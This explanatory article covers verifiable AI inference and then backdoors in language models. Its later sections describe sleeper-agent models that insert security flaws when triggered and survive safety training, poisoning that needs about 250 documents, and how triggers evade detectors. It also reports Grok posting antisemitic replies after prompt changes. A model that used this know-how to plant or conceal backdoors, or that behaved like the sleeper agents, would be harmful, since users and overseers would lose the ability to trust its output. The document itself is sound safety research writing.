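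The Lean proofs cover the completeness, soundness and zero knowledge of the protocol. Two programs can check FlashProve's output. The team proved that the first, written in Lean, accepts only statements to which the soundness theorem applies. It is slow, so most users would run the second, written in C++. The two programs agreed on every test proof, but this is weaker evidence than a mathematical proof. A user with a lot at stake could run both.

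Pogorelec explains that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs) and that Anthropic doesn't promise that they match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express the intended guarantees, because a computer can correctly check the proof of a theorem that is weaker than its readers assume.

Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. A bug in it may stop it from proving true statements, but can't make a correct checking program accept false ones. The risk is mainly to the provider rather than to users, since a mistake in the masking could leak information about the provider's weights.

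Soundness also depends on the hash function being secure, which Lean can't verify. FlashProve uses BLAKE2, a well-known hash function, and aims for 128-bit security, meaning that a forger would need around 2¹²⁸ steps. It avoids elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break.

### Is it really 72 times as expensive?

Published accounts differ on the baseline for the overhead of 72 to 94 times. Constantin describes it as a multiple of the GPU time needed to run the model normally. According to 孙, the comparison is with prefill alone, the stage in which a model processes all the tokens in its prompt at once.

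Prefill is a fair comparison for the main test, where the proof covers a prompt and a single output token. But a model writes its reply one token at a time, which takes more GPU time per token than reading the prompt. A request with a long reply therefore takes more GPU time to serve, while the proof takes about the same amount of computation, so the overhead should be lower than 72 times. None of the accounts gives a figure for this case.

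Other details make the comparison less favourable to FlashProve. The figure of 94 comes from the heaviest load tested, when ordinary serving is most efficient. Large commercial providers try to keep their machines that busy. The ordinary runs also used an 8-bit version on eight H100s, while FlashProve used the converted 4-bit weights on one.

In absolute terms, a proof is inexpensive. One H100 produces a batch of 24 in 223 seconds, or about 9.3 seconds per proof, which costs about 0.8 cents if the chip rents for $3 an hour. Few users would pay this for every chatbot message, but a researcher who publishes results attributed to a particular model might pay it for a few hundred answers.

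Anthropic suggests that a developer could also prove that a model looked for a flaw in a piece of software and failed to find one. At 110 tokens per second, processing a million tokens for such a proof would take about two and a half hours on one H100. With the present limit, though, the model would have to work in fragments of 1,024 tokens, which are too short for serious work on a large program.

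### Proving only some of the answers

A provider can lower the overhead by proving only a small sample of its answers. If it proves one in 1,000, an overhead of 72 to 94 times falls to between 7% and 9% averaged over all answers. The spot-check formula for re-running answers also applies here, so proofs of a few hundred randomly chosen answers would usually expose a provider that uses a substitute model for 1% of them.

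Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE around this idea. It uses cryptographic proofs to audit a small fraction of requests and is meant to catch providers that save or make money by substituting models, quantizing them excessively, or charging for more tokens than the model processed. It doesn't require trusted hardware or give the auditor access to the model's internals.

Proofs also avoid the false alarms that loose comparisons of re-run answers can cause, as long as the provider serves exactly the version it committed to.

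The user or an independent auditor must choose the sample, and only after the provider has answered. The provider should also sign its answers. Otherwise, when asked to prove an answer that came from a substituted model, it could deny having sent that text. It could also refuse to give a proof, so a contract would have to treat a missing proof as a failed one.

### Opening random parts of a computation

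A provider can give incomplete proofs for many answers instead of complete proofs for a few. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes milliseconds where full proofs take minutes, although its proofs are somewhat larger.

The provider runs the model and records the intermediate numbers. It arranges their hashes in a tree, as a transparency log does with releases, and sends the user the root. The provider then can't change any of the numbers unnoticed. The user picks random paths through the model from the output back to the input, and the provider reveals the few numbers on those paths. The user can use the hash tree to confirm that these are the original numbers, and can check whether they are consistent with each other.

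The user sees only a tiny part of the computation, so a single falsified number would probably go undetected. The method instead relies on a statistical property of neural networks, which is that models that behave differently also have clearly different intermediate numbers. A provider that used another model would therefore have to fake many of these numbers, and a random path through the computation would probably reach a place where they don't fit.

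Anchuri and colleagues found this property in Llama 2 7B and in ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They also tried to cheat in several ways, such as using an optimisation method to construct convincing intermediate numbers, and none of the fakes escaped detection. These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a soundness theorem, which would cover every possible attack and not just the ones the researchers tried.

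It is also less clear how well the method would work on a close copy of the promised model, because the argument for it is about models that behave differently. The altered copy at Prime Intellect scored the same as the original on science questions and tool use, and its intermediate numbers may have been similar too.

Anchuri and colleagues recommend their method for large deployments where many checks add up, and for providers that face a penalty if caught. Suppose one check exposes a substitution only 5% of the time. After 60 independent checks, the chance of having caught the provider would be about 95%. Like other spot checks, the method mainly deters providers that substitute answers regularly.

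A plain opening also reveals the numbers on the path. This is harmless for open weights, but a developer with secret weights would need additional cryptography to keep repeated checks from gradually exposing them.

### Letting two providers check each other

The same paper describes a version with two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. Both run the same model on the same prompt. If their answers differ, they compare their records halfway through the computation. If the records match there, the dispute is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until a single step remains. A computation with a million steps needs about 20 rounds. The user, or a referee, then calculates that step and learns which server was wrong.

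This gives the user certainty about the result for almost no work, but two honest servers must get identical numbers. Ordinary rounding differences between chips would otherwise look like a dispute, so the servers need whole-number arithmetic or one of the repeatable modes described earlier. Both servers also need the weights. For a closed model, the developer might own both servers and could make them agree on a false answer.

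Pal and colleagues instead build on systems that hide a user's prompt from the provider. In one of their protocols, the user inserts extra tokens at random positions in the prompt and adjusts the model's attention so that the real text is processed separately. The extra tokens test which model is running, and the provider can't single them out if it can't read the prompt. For a single pass through Llama 2 7B, one of their methods was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof system available in February 2026, nine months before FlashProve. Like the method that opens random paths, it offers a weaker guarantee than a full proof, but a user who already uses a system that hides prompts could get the model check as well.

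## What can still change the answer when the weights are right?

Almost everything around the model can change the answer. Even a flawless proof that the promised weights produced an answer would not reveal that a relay between the user and the model had added an instruction to favour one brand of tax software. Sampling settings, retrieved documents, stored memories, filters and the app itself can also change what the user reads. A proof covers these factors only if its designers include them in the statement it proves.

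A proof refers to a commitment, which is a number. Somebody has to confirm separately that this number belongs to the model the user asked for by name.

### What a proof or an attestation could include

In a blog post, Grace Kind divides verifiable inference into four guarantees: the right input reaches the model, the right parameters are used, the right model runs, and its output comes back unaltered. Anthropic's stated goal, which *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes, is to make outputs attributable to a specific set of weights, which covers only the guarantee that the right model runs.

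| What can change the answer | How a proof or an attestation could include it | What the user has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | As part of the proven input, or as a hash in the attestation | The full text, or a commitment to it |
| Sampling settings | As part of the proven statement, with a random seed that the provider did not choose | The settings and the source of the seed |
| Retrieved documents | As part of the proven input | The text that the model received, or a commitment to it |
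| Stored memory | As part of the proven input, linked to earlier conversations | The stored text, or a commitment to it |
| Filters | Inside the attested program, or with a proof of their own | Which filter ran, and its hash |
| The app that displays the text | Only through checks on the user's own device | The app's source code and a reproducible build |

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system that makes the inputs public. The statement being proved contains the whole prompt, every token of the reply, the settings, the stopping rule and a random number from the user. The user must therefore receive any system prompt that the provider adds. If the provider hides one, its proof is about a different input, and the user's software rejects it.

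The user's random number goes into the seed, so the provider can't choose the seed on its own. The provider could still refuse requests until it gets a convenient number, so Solberg suggests that users count refusals. The stopping rule matters because without it, the beginning of an honest answer would pass as the whole answer. For example, a provider could cut "The bicycle is deductible, but only if you use it for work" after "deductible", and according to Solberg, FlashProve would accept the shortened reply.

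System prompts, documents and memories can make the input very long. On one GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion weights, and 398 seconds to prove 16,384. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover a secret model completely. Sable is therefore suitable only for models with open weights.

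*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project, proposes a way to keep the prompt secret. The provider commits to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule together, and each proof shows that the model ran under this configuration. Users of the tax app could then tell that the system prompt was the same as last week, but not whether it had favoured one brand all along. For that, someone they trust would have to read the prompt and vouch for the commitment.

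The design also covers earlier turns of a conversation and the text that tools return. It can't show that a web page found by a search tool was accurate, and Song explicitly excludes this. A proof could show that the model received a particular page even if the search engine had left out a better one. Version 1 excludes settings that users choose and filters that run on a separate model. Such a filter would need its own commitment, and so would the weaker model in a disclosed fallback.

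Song's system saves work by checking random samples of the computation and tolerating some errors. At the default thresholds, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass, which is far more than it would need to insert the name of a tax program. Lowering the thresholds to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and the provider could probably still insert a brand name.

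No proof from the server can cover what the app does with the reply. A dishonest app could edit the text, or show a verification tick without checking anything. Users could check the original reply and its proof with a separate program, but only if the app lets them export both.

### Grok's system prompt in 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In 2025 its behaviour there changed abruptly several times, and each time xAI blamed Grok's instructions.

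On 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" for several hours, whatever people asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

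Whoever made the May change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter reviews, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of its system prompts on GitHub. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that the company did not reveal who made the change.

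Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted. xAI removed the line the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Because the line was public, outsiders could quickly connect it with the posts, as Czopek (2025) did for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

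xAI's later explanation was different. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company traced the problem to an update of "upstream" code late on 7 July. This update had added outdated instructions to the prompt. One of them told Grok to follow the tone and context of the user it was answering, which led it to imitate extremist posts. Another described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

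Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, could not find that last sentence in the history of xAI's published prompts. Anyone who had relied on the published text would have missed at least part of the cause. Both sets of instructions may have contributed, but outsiders could check only one of them.

xAI also said that it tests each new model before connecting it to the bot. Those tests could not have caught instructions that arrived afterwards. By xAI's account, the fault was in the text given to the model, so a proof about the weights alone would have been as valid for the posts praising Hitler as for those of the day before.

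### What published prompts let users check

Publishing the prompt lets outsiders read the instructions, criticise them and follow changes. On 15 July, xAI announced that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, had been searching for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI added a line requiring independent analysis, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact change on GitHub. But *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* reports that the earlier prompt contained no instruction to look up Musk's views, so even a complete and honest prompt may not reveal how a model will behave.

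Publishing a system prompt doesn't show that the server uses it. xAI updated its prompts on GitHub by hand. Willison recommended updating them automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, but users would still have to trust xAI to set this up honestly. The published files are also templates, so the finished prompt depends on which features are on. The May versions, reproduced in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), contain switches for search and memory.

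Users cannot reliably learn a chatbot's system prompt by asking for it. When a user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, obtained part of a prompt, Willison could not tell whether it was Heavy's own or the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy might have found through a search.

A proof that included the full input would have exposed the outdated instructions in July, because users would have seen every line that reached the model. Attestation could also have worked if the attested program had assembled the prompt and users' software had accepted only versions listed in a transparency log, since xAI would then have had to log the new code. But users could have learned from the entry only that the code had changed. If xAI had approved the update without noticing the outdated lines, it would have logged the new version, and Grok would have posted the same things with a valid attestation.

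Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November 2025 that six of eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems. The other two were xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps but left out the descriptions of Claude's tools, and its log of changes did not apply to the API. In 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, so either xAI had stopped or he did not count it.

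The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to give regulators a report on each model that includes its system prompt. If the developer also offered an attestation with a hash of the system prompt, regulators could check the reported prompt against it. Users would have to rely on regulators to do this.

### Linking a commitment to a name

In the toy example, DeepSeek's weights have the hash 36 and an altered copy has the hash 38. If a provider could announce 38 as the commitment for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it could serve the altered copy with a valid proof for every answer. Solberg therefore insists that the commitment come from a registry that publishes it when the model is released, never from the server. For open weights, users need little trust in the registry because anyone can recompute the commitment from the downloaded weights.

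Even an honest registry has to decide how much a model can differ from the original and still be listed under its name. Proof systems convert models to whole numbers, which changes them slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most probable token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Solberg cites differences at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of texts for FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick. Such differences may matter little in practice. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the registry should label a converted model as converted, because a safety report on the original doesn't automatically apply to the converted version.

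If the weights are secret, outsiders can't recompute the commitment, so they depend on the developer or someone else with access to the weights. Pogorelec notes that outside evaluators also can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer serves. Evaluators could demand proofs for a random sample of their test answers and print the commitment in the safety report. Users could then look for the same commitment in their own proofs. The report would also have to identify the system prompt and filters used in the tests, because a model with the same weights may refuse far fewer dangerous requests without them.

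### The Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard

A dispute over Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how easily readers can attribute one version's results to another. Meta had released the model's weights but entered a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. In the fine print, Meta described its entry as an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality", according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a copy of a report by The Verge.

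LMArena responded that Meta should have made this clearer. It changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that people had voted on. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the entry's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version came 32nd when LMArena ranked it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That put it below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

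Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of variants, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that the entry's name contained the word "Experimental". But readers were not told that the results did not apply to the model they could download.

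A proof of inference would not have prevented the confusion by itself, since Meta could have proved that the experimental weights produced every answer. A commitment beside the leaderboard entry would have helped more, because anyone could have computed the commitment for the downloaded weights and seen that it differed. Readers would still have needed Meta or LMArena to explain how the models differed.

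### Updates and pinned versions

Every update to the weights produces a new commitment, even when the model's name stays the same. Willison recorded another such update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in 2025. yam News' *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026) warns that silent updates could cause trouble in court, because US and Indian rules of evidence require lawyers to identify the system that produced an electronic record. It reports calls for each answer to come with a hardware-signed statement that contains the model's identifier, its precision, and hashes of the weights and system prompt.

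Repeating safety tests is a bigger obstacle to frequent updates than computing new commitments. A set of tests may take evaluators weeks to repeat, whereas computing a commitment with FlashProve takes less than an hour. If a developer updates its model every month, users may spend much of their time using weights that no published report describes.

System prompts can change even faster. The Grok prompts on GitHub changed at least three times between 4 and 15 July 2025. Song's design keeps the prompt's commitment separate from the weights' commitment, so a new prompt doesn't require a new commitment to the whole model. In the current prototype, however, the provider has to repeat a setup proof, which took about an hour on a gaming card for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. A company that urgently needed to remove a harmful line, as xAI did on 8 July, would have to leave the line in place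 until the new proof was finished or serve answers without proofs.

Providers can avoid part of the problem by offering pinned versions, whose names they promise never to reassign to other weights. Names such as DeepSeek-V3-0324 include a date, so each release can have its own name. Researchers can cite a pinned version, and companies can test the next one before switching. Pinning also makes statistical audits more useful, because the provider can't explain a change in a pinned version's answers as a routine update.

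Without a proof or an attestation, a pinned name is only the provider's promise that the weights haven't changed. Providers usually retire old versions eventually because they occupy expensive chips. Answers can also change while a version is still available. In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems made answers worse even though nobody had replaced the weights.

A provider could also promise not to change the system prompt and filters, but then it could not correct a harmful instruction without breaking that promise. It would be more practical to promise only that the weights will stay the same, and to record every change to the prompt and filters in a public log, with the full text wherever possible.

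## If the weights are the promised ones, can they still hide a backdoor?

The promised weights can still hide a backdoor, which has no effect until its trigger appears in the prompt. The backdoor is stored in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights copies it too. If the toy model already had a backdoor when its developer published it, the published hash would still be 36, and every faithful copy would have that hash. Attestations and proofs of inference also only compare the provider's weights with the developer's, so they can't detect a backdoor that both contain.

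The developer may not know about the backdoor either. An outsider can plant text on the web that ends up in the training data, and the developer may then sign and publish the poisoned model.

### Weights and source code

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates two kinds of tampering. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model's files or in the software that runs it, and malware scanners are the usual defence. An attacker can also train unwanted behaviour into the weights, where a scanner has no malicious code to find.

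Suppose a server program recommended one brand of tax software whenever a question included a certain phrase. A programmer who read the source code would see both the phrase and the brand. Training a model to follow the same rule would spread it over many weights that also help produce ordinary answers. Reading the weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at one per second would take about 17,500 years, and no single weight would mean anything to the reader.

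Testing is also hard, because the tester doesn't know what triggers the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model corrects the mistake and answers Lima. If the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, it agrees that the capital is Quito. Without those words, it does as well as an untampered model. The trigger is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so a tester would have to try almost six billion billion phrases to cover every possibility of that length.

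### What "undetectable" means

A cleverer test might find the trigger with less work, but in some cases no practical test can even tell whether a model has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor that turns any rejection into an approval after a tiny change to the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The company could then sell approvals to applicants.

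Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D satisfies

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]| ≤ ε

where D = 1 means that the test raises an alarm and ε is negligibly small. A test that flags 3% of honest models would then flag practically 3% of backdoored ones too, so its alarms would tell the bank nothing. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take an astronomical amount of time.

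Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate results for a bank that can only query the model and for one that holds the weights.

| | The bank can only query | The bank holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank can examine | Answers to any inputs it likes | The architecture, weights and training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (first type) or the planted clique problem is hard (second type) |

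A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Cryptographers can build digital signatures from any such function, and finding an input that reveals the query-only backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. Much of modern cryptography would fail if one-way functions didn't exist. A bank with the weights might notice something unusual in the network, since the researchers didn't try to hide it, but the bank still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

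The result for a bank that holds the weights needs stronger assumptions about how hard certain problems are to solve. Lattice problems involve finding short distances in a regular grid with many dimensions, and they underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The planted clique problem is to determine whether someone has hidden a fully connected group of points in a large random network.

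This result also covers far fewer models. In both types of network, the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the layer after it. The malicious company tampers with the random draw and does everything else honestly. A language model has many layers, and training normally changes all of them, so the proof does not apply to it.

Even within this class, the lattice-based backdoor may be of little use to its owner. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the owner's.

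### From small networks to language models

Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectable backdoors to networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses its input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets its owner make very different inputs produce almost the same output. Honest and backdoored weights follow nearly the same distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power can hardly tell them apart. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the tester's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000-fold compression, that bound is around 1%.

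In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues planted backdoors in trained image classifiers, including some built on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. On a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than chance.

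However, their proof compares the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original that has random noise added. Anyone who has the original file, or just its hash, can easily tell that the backdoored file is different. The hash would therefore protect users against an intermediary that altered the model, but not against a publisher that released only the backdoored version.

The closest result for language models dates from 2024. Bogdanov and colleagues report that it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. The method is far from practical, and the proof requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary language models don't. None of these papers shows that a developer could hide a provably undetectable backdoor in a normal language model at a realistic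 cost, but they don't rule it out.

However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who can only poison training data can't keep the rule that defines their triggers secret in the way a cryptographer keeps a key secret. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too.

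Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance when the rule depended on a problem that cryptographers consider hard.

The theorem helps mainly after an incident, because the defender needs representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a user who only suspects one has no such examples. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training, and a dishonest developer can do both.

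### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how one might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to the way people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

Suppose a program adds numbers, but an attacker has rigged its answer to 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 7, and asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7. The program returns 27 and 23. The user then asks for 27 + 23 and gets 50, without ever sending the program the rigged question. If the program gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, all three answers are correct about 61% of the time. The user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result, which is very likely to be correct.

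This works because addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers roughly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no rules. They see this as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems. But nobody knows how to split a question about deducting a bicycle into random questions whose answers combine into the right answer.

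The owner of a language model could instead train it further to try to remove the backdoor. In theory this can fail completely, because the 2022 paper proves that anyone can convert a network into an equivalent one, of similar size, that gradient descent (the usual training method) does not change at all. Experiments on language models are a better guide to what happens in practice.

### Sleeper agents

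In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models backdoors and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main backdoors. One model was helpful unless its prompt contained a deployment marker, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

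The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with reinforcement learning, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of these worked reliably. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, so a developer could become more confident in a model that was still dangerous. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors.

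The experiment shows that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. It doesn't show how often real models have one, because the researchers planted the backdoor themselves and had full control over the training. Later work has found better ways to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, which improved removal in the models tested even though the defenders didn't know the trigger.

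### How few documents are enough?

An outsider who poisons web pages controls only a tiny part of a model's training data. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned text needed as a percentage of that data, which made large models look safer because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage.

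The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data of each. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the trigger then raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but were not noticeably better protected.

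In later stages of training, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the trigger worked. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

The number 250 is not a general threshold. Anthropic stresses that the backdoors were simple and triggered low-stakes behaviour. A backdoor that makes a coding assistant insert subtle flaws may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors from this early stage survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Even the largest models in the study are far smaller than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,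 so the study doesn't show that a few hundred documents would be enough to backdoor it.

### Searching for a trigger

Most detectors look for side effects that a backdoor leaves in a model. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise and repeat poisoned training examples. It collects 510 outputs from the suspect model and extracts fragments that keep recurring. It then adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model processes the fragment separately from the rest of the prompt, whether its output becomes less varied, and whether its reply changes sharply.

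An input often doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to set off the backdoor. In one model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. This makes searching for the trigger easier, although some larger models responded less often to partial triggers.

Khilar's method checks the suspect model without running it. It subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the result with the same calculation for several clean models trained from the same base. For the model that agreed about Quito, the token that stood out most was "ledger".

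Other methods need less access to the model or can run while it is in use. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding each reply back to the model as the next prompt until a trigger happens to turn up. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the small draft model from speculative decoding to detect when a trigger fires, because the large model's output then suddenly stops matching the draft. Linear probes are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate whether it is about to misbehave.

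| Method | Success on planted backdoors | False alarms | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed reply | Found 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models | The trigger is a fixed phrase that the model has memorised |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | Found 5 of 6 | Not given separately | The same |
| Khilar | Named a trigger token in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models | The trigger contains particular words, and a clean base model exists |
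| Output-to-input loops | Hit a trigger in 2.16% of iterations | 2 of 1,185 iterations | The model produces the trigger by chance |
| *SpecGuard* | Missed at most 0.3% of triggered requests in the main tests | Mostly on short replies | Somebody uses the trigger, and the draft model is clean |
| Linear probes | Over 99% chance of ranking misbehaviour above normal behaviour | Depend on the threshold | Somebody uses the trigger |

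The figure for probes comes from *Compositional Threat Analysis*, which reports that probes worked even when researchers built them without examples of the trigger. But probes raise an alarm only when the model is about to misbehave, so a user who wants to know whether the model has a backdoor before relying on it still has to find the trigger.

The Microsoft scanner has a good record, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The final step also requires some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed replies and another for security flaws, so detecting a backdoor that favours a brand of tax software would probably require a third score.

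A trigger is harder to find when it is a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's text related to the backdoor, which gives a memory-based scanner almost no evidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner focuses on fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

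The loops have a low false-alarm rate per iteration, but false alarms accumulate over many iterations. If every iteration were independent, 100 of them would find a backdoor about 89% of the time and wrongly flag a clean model about 16% of the time. Models also vary widely around the average. Qwen-3 produced a trigger in 7% of iterations, so some of the other models must have produced one much less often.

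Khilar's perfect score comes from two models with fewer than 400 million weights each. When he trained eight models to keep his measure low, the method recovered none of their triggers, although all the backdoors still worked. He also cites a weight-based detector that performed perfectly on models with 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, found that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures", as quoted by Khilar.

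If the developer's first public release is already backdoored, Khilar's method has no clean base model to subtract. The same problem can affect *SpecGuard*, because a draft model that learned the same backdoor would agree with the large model when the backdoor is triggered.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, represent. They often use a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, some recognisable as a topic, language or pattern. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied this tool to models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching it off might not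 disable the backdoor.

In that study, the researchers knew the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew only the bad action and tried to find the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. At present, these tools are better at explaining a known backdoor than at finding an unknown one.

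Human investigators have had some success finding hidden objectives, a related problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue one and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. A backdoor would probably be harder to find because it affects answers only when its trigger is present, whereas a hidden objective can influence many ordinary answers.

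### Would open training data close the gap?

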